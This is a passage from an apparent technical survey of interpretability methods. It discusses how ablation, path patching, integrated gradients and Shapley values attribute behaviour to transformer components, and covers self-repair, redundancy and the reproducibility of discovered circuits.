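The metric matters because the same change can look large on one scale and tiny on another. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. If the answer's probability was 50%, it rises to 88%, but if it was already 99%, it rises only to 99.9%. A metric that records whether the right answer ranks first may not change in either case. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, and trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

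Miller and colleagues tested how far such choices affect the score of a finished circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference:

- Replacing individual connections outside the circuit, where Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads, gave much higher scores. At the token positions specified by the circuit, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.
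- Using resampled activations gave lower scores than using means, though the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole heads.
- Replacing activations at every token position also lowered the scores.

The score also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with some reaching tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% could hide large errors in both directions.

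### Would another analyst find the same circuit?

Miller and colleagues mostly varied how they tested an existing circuit, while Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, also varied the search for the circuit. The study starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions.

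The model was GPT-2 small and the task was again Mary-and-John. Mahale combined different search methods, replacement values, corrupted prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt formats and random seeds, taking every option from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 specifications. A fixed rule then turned each resulting circuit into a short claim about which layers dominated (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed in size.

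Only 7,561 specifications produced a circuit and therefore a claim. In 73.2% of the pairs among these, the two claims differed. The most common claim, from 41.1% of these specifications, was that the behaviour is located in a distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it is located in a sparse circuit dominated by late layers. The circuits also shared few edges. In the median pair, only 4% of the edges in at least one circuit were in both.

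Standardising one choice would not eliminate the disagreement. The metric was the most influential choice, but when Mahale compared only specifications with the same metric, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Among specifications with the same type of replacement value, 70.1% of pairs disagreed.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and size was part of the claim. Among circuits with the same number of edges, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size. The searches therefore found something about the model, even though their results varied.

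This advantage over chance was clearest in small circuits. At 10 edges, discovered circuits disagreed in 45% of pairs and random ones in 73%. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed more often than discovered ones, but only because a random selection that large includes edges from almost every head and MLP, so the resulting claim is nearly always the same. At 5,000 edges and above, all the discovered circuits also gave the same claim, which lowers the overall figure of 27.5%.

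The 73.2% disagreement figure needs caution because it comes from one author's study of one small model on one task, using Mahale's own rule for turning circuits into claims. Leaving size out of the claim lowers the disagreement to 57.3%. The threshold rule also rejected 0.3% of specifications using the comprehensiveness metric but 77.9% of those using the sufficiency metric, so comprehensiveness was the metric in 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and reports these problems openly, but a different set of remaining specifications could have given a different percentage. The study did not test optimal ablation because the software does not include it.

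The specifications also don't all measure the same thing. Comprehensiveness roughly measures what the model loses without the circuit, and sufficiency measures what the circuit can do alone. Two analysts who use different metrics may both be right. Their claims conflict when shortened to a phrase like "early layers dominate", which leaves out what each of them measured.

### Is importance arbitrary?

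One might conclude from all this that a component's importance is whatever the analyst makes it. But the dependence on choices disappears once the choices are part of the claim. A complete claim compares two specific conditions:

effect of z = average over prompts x in D of [ m(x) − m(x | do(z = r(x))) ]

Here D is the set of prompts, m is the metric and r is the rule that supplies the replacement value. If the rule is random, the average also runs over its random draws. Once D, m and r are fixed, the network's weights determine the answer, so two researchers who compute it should agree apart from sampling error.

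Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a network's weights. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries information that the program uses only to determine each token's position. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact because token positions are the same for every input.

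Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, but the three search algorithms they tested used or approximated resampling. The algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues ran all three on edges and graded them against the correct circuit under resampling, and each recovered it perfectly.

The researcher still has to decide which comparison is worth making. For the Mary-and-John task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next. They recommend mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

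Some comparisons have a definite answer that is of little use. Setting the two neurons to the centre of their circle has an exact effect on the output, but no input produces that state. An analyst can also try many comparisons and report only the one with the most striking result. Choosing the comparison before seeing the results prevents this, but merely stating it in full does not.

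## Why can a component that contributes show no effect when it is removed?

An ablation gives a definite result once a researcher has fixed the prompts, the metric and the replacement value, but that result can be zero for a component that contributes to the behaviour. In the toy network, where M = min(1, A + B) + 0.5 × C, removing A leaves M at 1.5 because B is still on. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades because a well-known theory of causation uses the same reasoning as ablation.

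### Rocks and boulders

In 1748 David Hume described a cause as an object such that, "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". Another philosopher, David Lewis, gave the idea a precise form in 1973. As Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains, Lewis held that an event E causally depends on an event C if two statements are true:

1. If C had occurred, E would have occurred.
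2. If C had not occurred, E would not have occurred.

When both events occurred, only the second statement is in doubt. Ablation tests it by removing a component and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Mueller argues that the known failures of this test also affect research that relies on it.

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. The rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have shattered it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken. So the breaking doesn't depend on either throw individually, though it does depend on the pair. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each would be enough alone.

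Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Suzy broke the bottle, but the breaking still doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. This is called preemption, where one cause acts and keeps a backup from acting.

Lewis also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from one to the other, even when E doesn't depend directly on C. Chains have their own problem because dependence is not transitive, as Mueller illustrates with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Her survival depends on her ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder. But her survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since she would have lived if it had never moved.

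Mueller found a similar gap in a published circuit for how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit included a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The original search had left them out because their effects on the answer were too small.

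We can infer from a chain of dependences that the last link depends on the first if the middle link lies on every path between them and the first link can put the middle one into every state the middle one can take. Mueller doubts that many heads or neurons are bottlenecks of this kind. The whole residual stream at a given layer is one, but it is too coarse to explain much.

In the toy network, overdetermination makes the scores of A and B depend on whether they are removed or restored. As with noising and denoising, A and B each score 0 when removed from the full state and 1 when restored to the empty one, while C scores 0.5 both times. The whole network produces an M of 1.5, but the removal scores add up to 0.5 and the restoration scores to 2.5. This happens because switching A on adds 1 − B, where B is between 0 and 1. Removal measures A's effect with B at 1, and restoration measures it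 with B at 0. Both measurements are correct, so A has no single contribution that holds for every level of B.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues first documented preemption in language models. After identifying the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, they knocked out all three at once to check whether other heads did the same job. The circuit still worked, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads that were now writing the right name. They selected the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers.

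Some of these heads were active in the intact model. Four closely resembled the name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

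*The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 study from Google DeepMind, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model whose training did not use dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2, but it can't be the general explanation. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured two things for each layer:

- its direct effect, meaning what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer;
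- its total effect, meaning how much that logit changes when the layer's output comes from other prompts instead.

In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. To find out why, the researchers measured the direct effects of all the later layers again after each ablation. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more.

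The later MLPs also changed. In the intact model many of them lowered the logit of the top answer, partly undoing what the attention layers had added. With an attention layer gone, they lowered it less. The study calls this erasure and compares it with self-repair in a small model, where x is a component's output, u is its normal value and the network's output is

y = x + f

Suppose one component outputs x, a later component adds f(x), and the result is y = x + f(x). If f(x) = −x, the later component always cancels x (erasure), and y is always 0. If f(x) is 0 when x has its normal value u, and u when x is set to zero, the later component replaces the missing x (self-repair), and y is u either way. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases. Ablation therefore gives the same null result for a component whose output never reaches the answer and for one that was producing the answer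 by itself.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also fairly predictable from the direct effect of the ablated attention layer, which at layer 23 of 32 accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers responded. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined

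self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Researchers have found this effect, called self-repair, for many heads in the later layers, across several families of models. It was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

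Part of the compensation for a removed head happens without any backup. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor gets smaller and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and its removal makes everything else 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it has fallen by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

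Another part of the compensation has been traced to small groups of MLP neurons that erase less when the head is removed. These neurons vary between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Some attention heads behave similarly. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), GPT-2 small's negative heads suppress a name partly because earlier heads have promoted it, so they suppress less when the name mover heads are removed. This does not explain the backup heads, most of which changed little when the direction representing the correct name was removed from their input.

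Rushing and Nanda suggest that "backup" may be the wrong description of these heads, because they move names in other kinds of text without any ablation. They also start moving names on the Mary-and-John task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The signal to move a name may stay in the stream until some head acts on it. Rushing and Nanda call this view speculative and mention, as evidence against it, that ablating previous token heads or induction heads does not seem to trigger self-repair.

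Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one wrote. The correction also grew when the earlier layer wrote more. If the correction depends on the earlier layer's output, removing that layer also removes some of the correction, and the measured effect understates how much the layer wrote. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups that Wang and colleagues found there.

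Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will hinder the search for circuits. The search only has to identify which components belong in the circuit, and a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they still rank highest even if the network repairs half the damage. This argument is weaker for borderline components, and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, simple ablation finds the active cause and misses the backup. However, ablation misses both if the backup compensates fully.

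### Inputs that would each be enough

Overdetermination was harder to find than preemption. In 2024 Mueller wrote that researchers had shown overdetermination was possible in language models and that redundancy was common, but that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large model. Showing this would require finding a group of components that have the same effect whether some or all of them are active. Mueller thought that contributions to an effect usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference.

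One way to look for overdetermination is to remove several components together and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. In the toy network, removing A or B alone does no damage, and removing both causes damage of 1. If M were A × B, removing either would cause damage of 1, so the separate effects would sum to 2, but removing both would also cause damage of only 1. Joint damage greater than the sum therefore suggests that components can substitute for one another, while smaller joint damage suggests that they need one another or that one passes information to the next.

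*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLPs include units built from logical operations. Removing a single unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing a block of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Overdetermination would produce this pattern, though the network was specially designed. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found the opposite for ten components that make a model overstate its confidence, where removing them together had a much smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

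Removing several components together can have a small effect even without redundancy. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed up to 15 learned features from GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task. The logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33 and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%, and the paper concludes that the network has redundant pathways. But each feature responds mainly to one name. Removing a feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on the others. If most of the test prompts used other names, the average effect would be small with or without redundancy.

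Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, approach the problem by classifying connections. They treat any component that receives inputs from others as a logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The type of gate determines what a single intervention can reveal:

| Gate | Corrupting one input in a clean run (noising) | Restoring one input in a corrupted run (denoising) |
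|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Effect of that input | Effect of that input |

Noising therefore recovers the inputs to AND gates but misses those to OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. Both recover the inputs to ADDER gates. A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better because it keeps one of the two inputs to an OR gate, as it did with A and B in the toy network. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer with two attention heads. Their function for the OR gate gives the same result as min(1, A + B) in the toy network.

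They then ran noising and denoising searches on GPT-2 small. They labelled an edge AND if only the noising search kept it, OR if only the denoising search kept it, and ADDER if both did. As a check, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is partly built into the labels, because the noising search had already found those edges unimportant, so the comparison between one and two edges is a better test.

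If noising misses OR inputs, the circuits it finds should be incomplete, meaning that they leave out components that take part in the behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing whole circuits from the model and measuring how much performance fell, using three tasks, three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing circuits found by combining noising and denoising reduced performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, which scores each edge with all the others intact and so finds no OR inputs.

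The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds for each setting and counted the edges that differed between each pair. For ACDC circuits of 1,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, pairs found by noising alone differed by about 22 more edges than pairs found by the combined search. For a method that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent, the gap was about 90 edges. Some of the disagreement between analysts that Mahale measured may have the same cause, because two searches can each keep a different input to the same OR gate.

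In the Mary-and-John circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. For instance, induction heads needed input from both previous token heads and duplicate token heads. The labelling method did not guarantee this pattern, which fits the idea that OR inputs are interchangeable.

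These results partly supply what Mueller found missing, but they come from GPT-2 small, which is not a large model. The labels also depend on where each search stops, so an ordinary ADDER edge near the cutoff can appear in only one of the two circuits. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits about the same number of edges. They concede that the combined circuits are mostly no more faithful than those from noising, so the benefit so far is mainly theoretical.

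Denoising also doesn't solve preemption. It copies a component's activation from the clean run, and copying the activation of a backup that was idle in that run does nothing useful. A researcher has to disable the active cause first to find the backup.

### Making a difference in the right setting

Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to repair the counterfactual test so that it gives the right answer about the rocks. J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. In his example, a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit is not enough alone, because a fire also needs oxygen and something flammable nearby. Together these conditions are enough, but without the short circuit they would not be. The combination was not necessary, because other conditions could also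 have burned the house down.

Richard Wright, a legal scholar, developed a similar test in the 1980s for cases in which each of two people's actions would have been enough to cause the harm. An action counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were sufficient for the outcome. In the toy network, A passes the test for the outcome "M is at least 1" because the set containing only A is sufficient and A is necessary to it. B passes for the same reason, even though neither is necessary to the larger set containing both. When Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's throw fails the test. Any sufficient set that needs his throw would also have to include an intact bottle when his rock arrives, and by then the bottle is already broken.

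Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the counterfactual test but changed the circumstances in which it applies. A cause need only make a difference with some of the other variables held at suitable values. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a version that Halpern published in 2015. In that version, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

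1. X really had the values x, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables W such that, with W held at the values it actually had, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have occurred without X, as *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) points out. In the preemption case, W can contain the fact that Billy's rock did not touch the bottle. Holding that fixed and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw is a cause. Interpretability researchers do something similar with path patching, which holds the other attention heads at their original activations and so keeps the backup heads from compensating. This let Wang and colleagues find the name movers even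 though knocking them out had little effect.

When the rocks hit together, holding other variables at their actual values doesn't make the outcome depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's throw still breaks the bottle. Under the 2015 definition, the two throws are therefore jointly a cause, and each is part of a cause. Halpern also counts a part of a cause as a cause. Earlier versions allowed W to take values it did not actually have, with extra conditions to rule out spurious causes. Under those versions, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, because one can suppose that Billy did not throw.

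The definition can also be used to grade causes. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) uses a degree of responsibility, usually calculated as 1 ÷ (1 + k), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the cause made a difference. For the outcome "M reaches 1.5" in the toy network, C has a responsibility of 1, because removing it alone prevents the outcome. A has a responsibility of 1/2, because B would have to be off first.

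On any of these tests, a component is involved if *some* suitable setting exists in which it makes a difference. A researcher who finds one has proved the claim, but a researcher who fails to find one has ruled out only the settings she tried. To show that a head in GPT-2 small is not involved by this method, she would have to consider about 10⁴³ combinations of the other 143 heads being on or off, even with a single replacement value for each. (Shapley values average a component's effect over all such combinations.)

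The right settings for the other heads depend on the question. If a backup name mover was idle in a particular run, it did not help produce that run's answer, and testing it with the other heads held at their actual values shows this. But someone planning to edit or remove the name movers also needs to know about the backup, so the relevant test is one with the name movers switched off.

### Searching for redundant causes

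Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is inactive, and counting the component as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour as expected. This extends noising and denoising to cases without matched pairs of prompts. To handle preemption, the researcher can switch off the components she has already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did.

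In overdetermination, removing any one of the causes changes nothing, so single removals give no starting point for a search. Mueller thinks some search over sets of components may be necessary and suggests greedy methods, since trying every set is not feasible. More varied prompts can also help. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political ones, and both make the name of a country more likely. They may always be active together on a narrow set of questions and look interchangeable, but a broader set will include questions that activate only one of them. Mueller also proposes building toy models with known overdetermination and preemption, so that researchers can check whether a search method finds them.

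One obvious objection to the bottle comparison is that a logit can rise by any amount, while a bottle is either broken or not, so removing even a largely redundant component will usually have some effect. Lewis similarly revised his account in 2000 to include causes that affect how or when an event happens. If contributions are mostly additive, as Mueller himself says they often are, removing components one at a time will reveal them.

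The reply works when contributions add up, but it is weaker when they saturate. Suppose two neurons feed a later component whose output follows the S-shaped curve σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). Its input s is −2 with both neurons off, and each neuron adds 4. The output is then 0.12 with neither neuron, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. Removing one neuron from the intact network lowers the output by about 0.12, whereas restoring one when both are off raises it by 0.76. The effect of removal is not zero, but a search that keeps only components with a removal effect above 0.2 would discard both neurons, even though together they account for almost all of the output. Mueller makes the same point about circuits in general, that a threshold turns continuous measurements back into a list of causes and non-causes.

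Mueller warns that the components a search misses may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, removing components one at a time will tend to miss the ones that carry those kinds, however many prompts the researcher tests.

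## Can the whole effect be divided among all the components?

Switching on all three components of the toy network raises M from 0 to 1.5, but their removal scores add up to 0.5 and their restoration scores to 2.5. Other methods give scores that always add up to the total effect. This is the summation property, called efficiency in game theory and completeness in many machine-learning papers.

However, there is more than one way to divide the same total.

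### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest division is to write each logit as the sum of the components' direct contributions, which researchers call direct logit attribution.

The split is exact if the researcher records the standard deviation that the final normalisation divides by in the actual run and uses it for every component. As Ferrando and colleagues note, the normalisation is then a linear step plus a constant. The components' shares and the constant's contribution add up exactly to the logit. Subtracting each component's share of the "John" logit from its share of the "Mary" logit divides the logit difference in the same way.

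These shares leave out indirect effects, which can be large. Take a model with two layers, one attention head in each, and a residual stream consisting of a single number that starts at 1. Head 1 adds 2 times what it reads, and head 2 adds 3 times what it reads. After head 1 the stream is 3, and after head 2 it is 3 + 9 = 12. Following each route separately gives

12 = 1 (input) + 2 (head 1 only) + 3 (head 2 only) + 6 (head 1, then head 2)

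Direct logit attribution gives head 1 a share of 2 and head 2 a share of 9, which includes all of the joint effect of 6 because head 2 wrote it. But removing head 1 would reduce the output by 8, to 1 + 3 = 4. In the Mary-and-John circuit, a direct split likewise assigns the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers.

One could keep the joint 6 as a separate item and list every route through the network, but the number of routes doubles with each added layer, even with one head per layer. This expansion into routes is also exact only if attention patterns are fixed and there are no MLPs.

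### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients can give credit for indirect contributions as well. The researcher chooses a baseline state, moves all the components gradually from the baseline to their actual values, and adds up the effect of each one along the way:

share of i = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (slope of m with respect to zᵢ at z′ + α(z − z′)) dα

Here z is the actual state, z′ is the baseline, m is the metric, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual state. The shares add up to m(z) − m(z′) because the metric's rate of change at each point on the path is the sum of the components' contributions. The averaged gradients that improve attribution patching approximate this integral.

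In the toy network, suppose A, B and C all equal t, which rises from 0 to 1. The capped part of M is min(1, 2t). Its slope with respect to A is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so A's share is 0.5. B's share is also 0.5 by symmetry. M's slope with respect to C is 0.5 all the way, so C's share is 0.5. The three shares add up to 1.5. Using only the slopes at the end of the path, where all three components are on, would give A and B shares of 0.

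The shares depend on the baseline. If the path starts with B on and the other two off, M rises only from 1 to 1.5. A gets 0 because the cap has already been reached, B gets 0 because it doesn't change, and C gets 0.5. These shares also add up to the total change in M, which is now 0.5.

Applying the method inside a transformer takes care, because changing an early component changes the later ones. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give each component a dial that mixes its normal output with its output on another prompt. Integrating the gradients along a straight path through the dial settings ensures that the scores still add up to the total effect. A common shortcut, which they use as a baseline, averages each component's gradient while moving only the input from one prompt to the other. These scores need not add up to the total, because internal activations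 need not change at a steady rate as the input does. The shortcut can also count the same effect twice, once at an early head and again at a later head that reads from it.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his method in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let V(S) be the metric when only the components in the set S are on, and let n be the number of components. The share of component i is

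share of i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

where |S| is the number of components in S. An equivalent description is easier to follow. Put the components in some order, switch them on one by one, and credit each with the change in the metric when its turn comes. Do this for every possible order and take the average. The toy network has six orders:

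| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 1.5, because each order starts with everything off and ends with everything on. The averages therefore also add up to 1.5. A gets full credit when it comes before B and none when it comes after, so its share is halfway between its removal score of 0 and its restoration score of 1.

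Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four conditions that Shapley values satisfy:

1. The shares add up to the total.
2. Components that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
3. A component that never makes a difference gets zero.
4. If the metric is the sum of two other metrics, each share is the sum of the shares for those two.

The main argument for using Shapley values is that no other rule satisfies all four conditions. Once V is fixed, accepting the conditions determines how the total is divided.

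Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the toy network but can differ on others. Suppose M = A × B². When each component is either on or off, this equals A × B, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B, because its shares depend on how M behaves when the components are partly on. Both divisions add up to 1, so the summation property doesn't determine which is right.

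In the two-head model, the heads together raise the output from 1 to 12. The Shapley values divide this increase of 11 into 5 for head 1 and 6 for head 2, so each head gets its own term and half of the joint term of 6. Direct logit attribution divided the same increase into 2 and 9.

### Estimating the shares in real networks

Exact Shapley values require the metric for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n components, which is easy when n is small. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the query, key and value inputs of a single attention head as three players. Each input comes from the clean prompt if it is in the subset and from the corrupted prompt otherwise. Eight combinations are enough to divide the head's importance exactly among the three inputs.

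For larger networks, researchers sample orders at random and average each component's contribution over them. In the toy network, A adds either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation of its contribution across orders is 0.5. With 1,000 sampled orders, the standard error of its estimated share is about 0.016. The estimates still add up to the exact total, as long as the researcher goes through every component in each sampled order.

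Dixit and colleagues used 1,000 orders to study the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer of the model contains eight alternative MLPs, called experts, and two of them are active for each token. The model's 256 experts form about 10⁷⁷ subsets. The researchers removed an expert by leaving out its contribution, and measured performance on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. The calculation took just under nine days on one GPU.

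One expert in an early layer had an exceptionally large share on all the tasks. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing all seven other experts in its layer made no significant difference. The researchers then used the arithmetic shares to choose which experts to remove when testing the model on a separate set of school maths problems, where it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 40 experts with the largest shares reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the 70 with the smallest shares reduced it by 14%, about as much as removing a single expert with a large share.

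An earlier study developed a faster estimate. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, wanted to find the most important of 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.) They replaced a filter's output with its mean and used two shortcuts:

- They stopped working through an order once they had removed so many filters that the network no longer functioned.
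- They kept sampling only those filters whose confidence interval still contained the cutoff for the top 100.

On a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the samples per filter from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. Because the filters no longer have the same number of samples, the estimates may not add up exactly to the total. That matters little if the aim is to find the top filters.

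Removing the ten filters with the largest shares cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Removing the top 30 reduced accuracy to chance. When Ghorbani and Zou instead chose filters by conductance, an extension of integrated gradients to internal neurons, they had to remove about twice as many to reach chance. They also tried to find the filters needed for particular classes of image, such as zebras, and Shapley values worked better overall for this than removing filters one at a time.

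Negative shares can also help identify components to remove. In a separate network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative shares of accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original dataset.

These results show that the shares were a good way to find important groups of components. But the evidence for each group's importance comes from removing the group, and one couldn't have calculated from the shares how much damage that would do.

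### Different mechanisms, same shares

Three networks with two components each correspond to the OR, AND and ADDER gates of Chen and colleagues. All three output 1 when both components are on, and the ADDER network adds 0.5 for each component that is on.

| Network | Shapley shares | Loss from removing one | Gain from switching on one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
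| Sum | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients, computed from all components off to all components on, also assigns 0.5 to each of the two components in every case. So dividing the whole effect among the components doesn't show whether removing one would destroy the behaviour or do nothing. Removal and restoration do distinguish the networks, although the effects they measure need not sum to the whole effect.

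Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in 2024. As Arora and colleagues describe it, any method that has the summation property and is linear (the fourth condition above) can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes. This is a worst-case result, so the scores can still be useful on actual networks, where Ghorbani and Zou's were much better than random.

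Redundancy also makes shares smaller. If ten components can each produce the whole effect alone, each gets a share of only 0.1. Ghorbani and Zou found that shares were more concentrated around zero in a network trained with dropout than in one trained without it, and that removing the top filters did less damage to the dropout network. They suggest that dropout had encouraged redundancy.

Even a component that always makes a difference can have a share of zero. Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that help performance only if both are present or both are absent. If performance is 1 in those two cases and 0 otherwise, adding either neuron lowers performance by 1 when the other is absent and raises it by 1 when the other is present. These changes average to 0, so each neuron's Shapley value is 0. A nonzero Shapley value does prove that a component makes a difference in some setting.

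### Scoring combinations

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions can't reveal whether two neurons are redundant, and suggest analysing pairs. The simplest interaction score for a pair is

interaction of A and B = V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither)

This score is −1 for the OR network, 1 for the AND network and 0 for the sum. A negative score means the components' effects overlap, and a positive score means the components have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

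Interaction scores also explain why the Shapley values are the same in the OR and AND networks. A component's Shapley value is its effect when switched on alone, plus half of its interaction with each partner, plus a third of each three-way interaction that includes it, and so on. A therefore gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the OR network and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the AND network.

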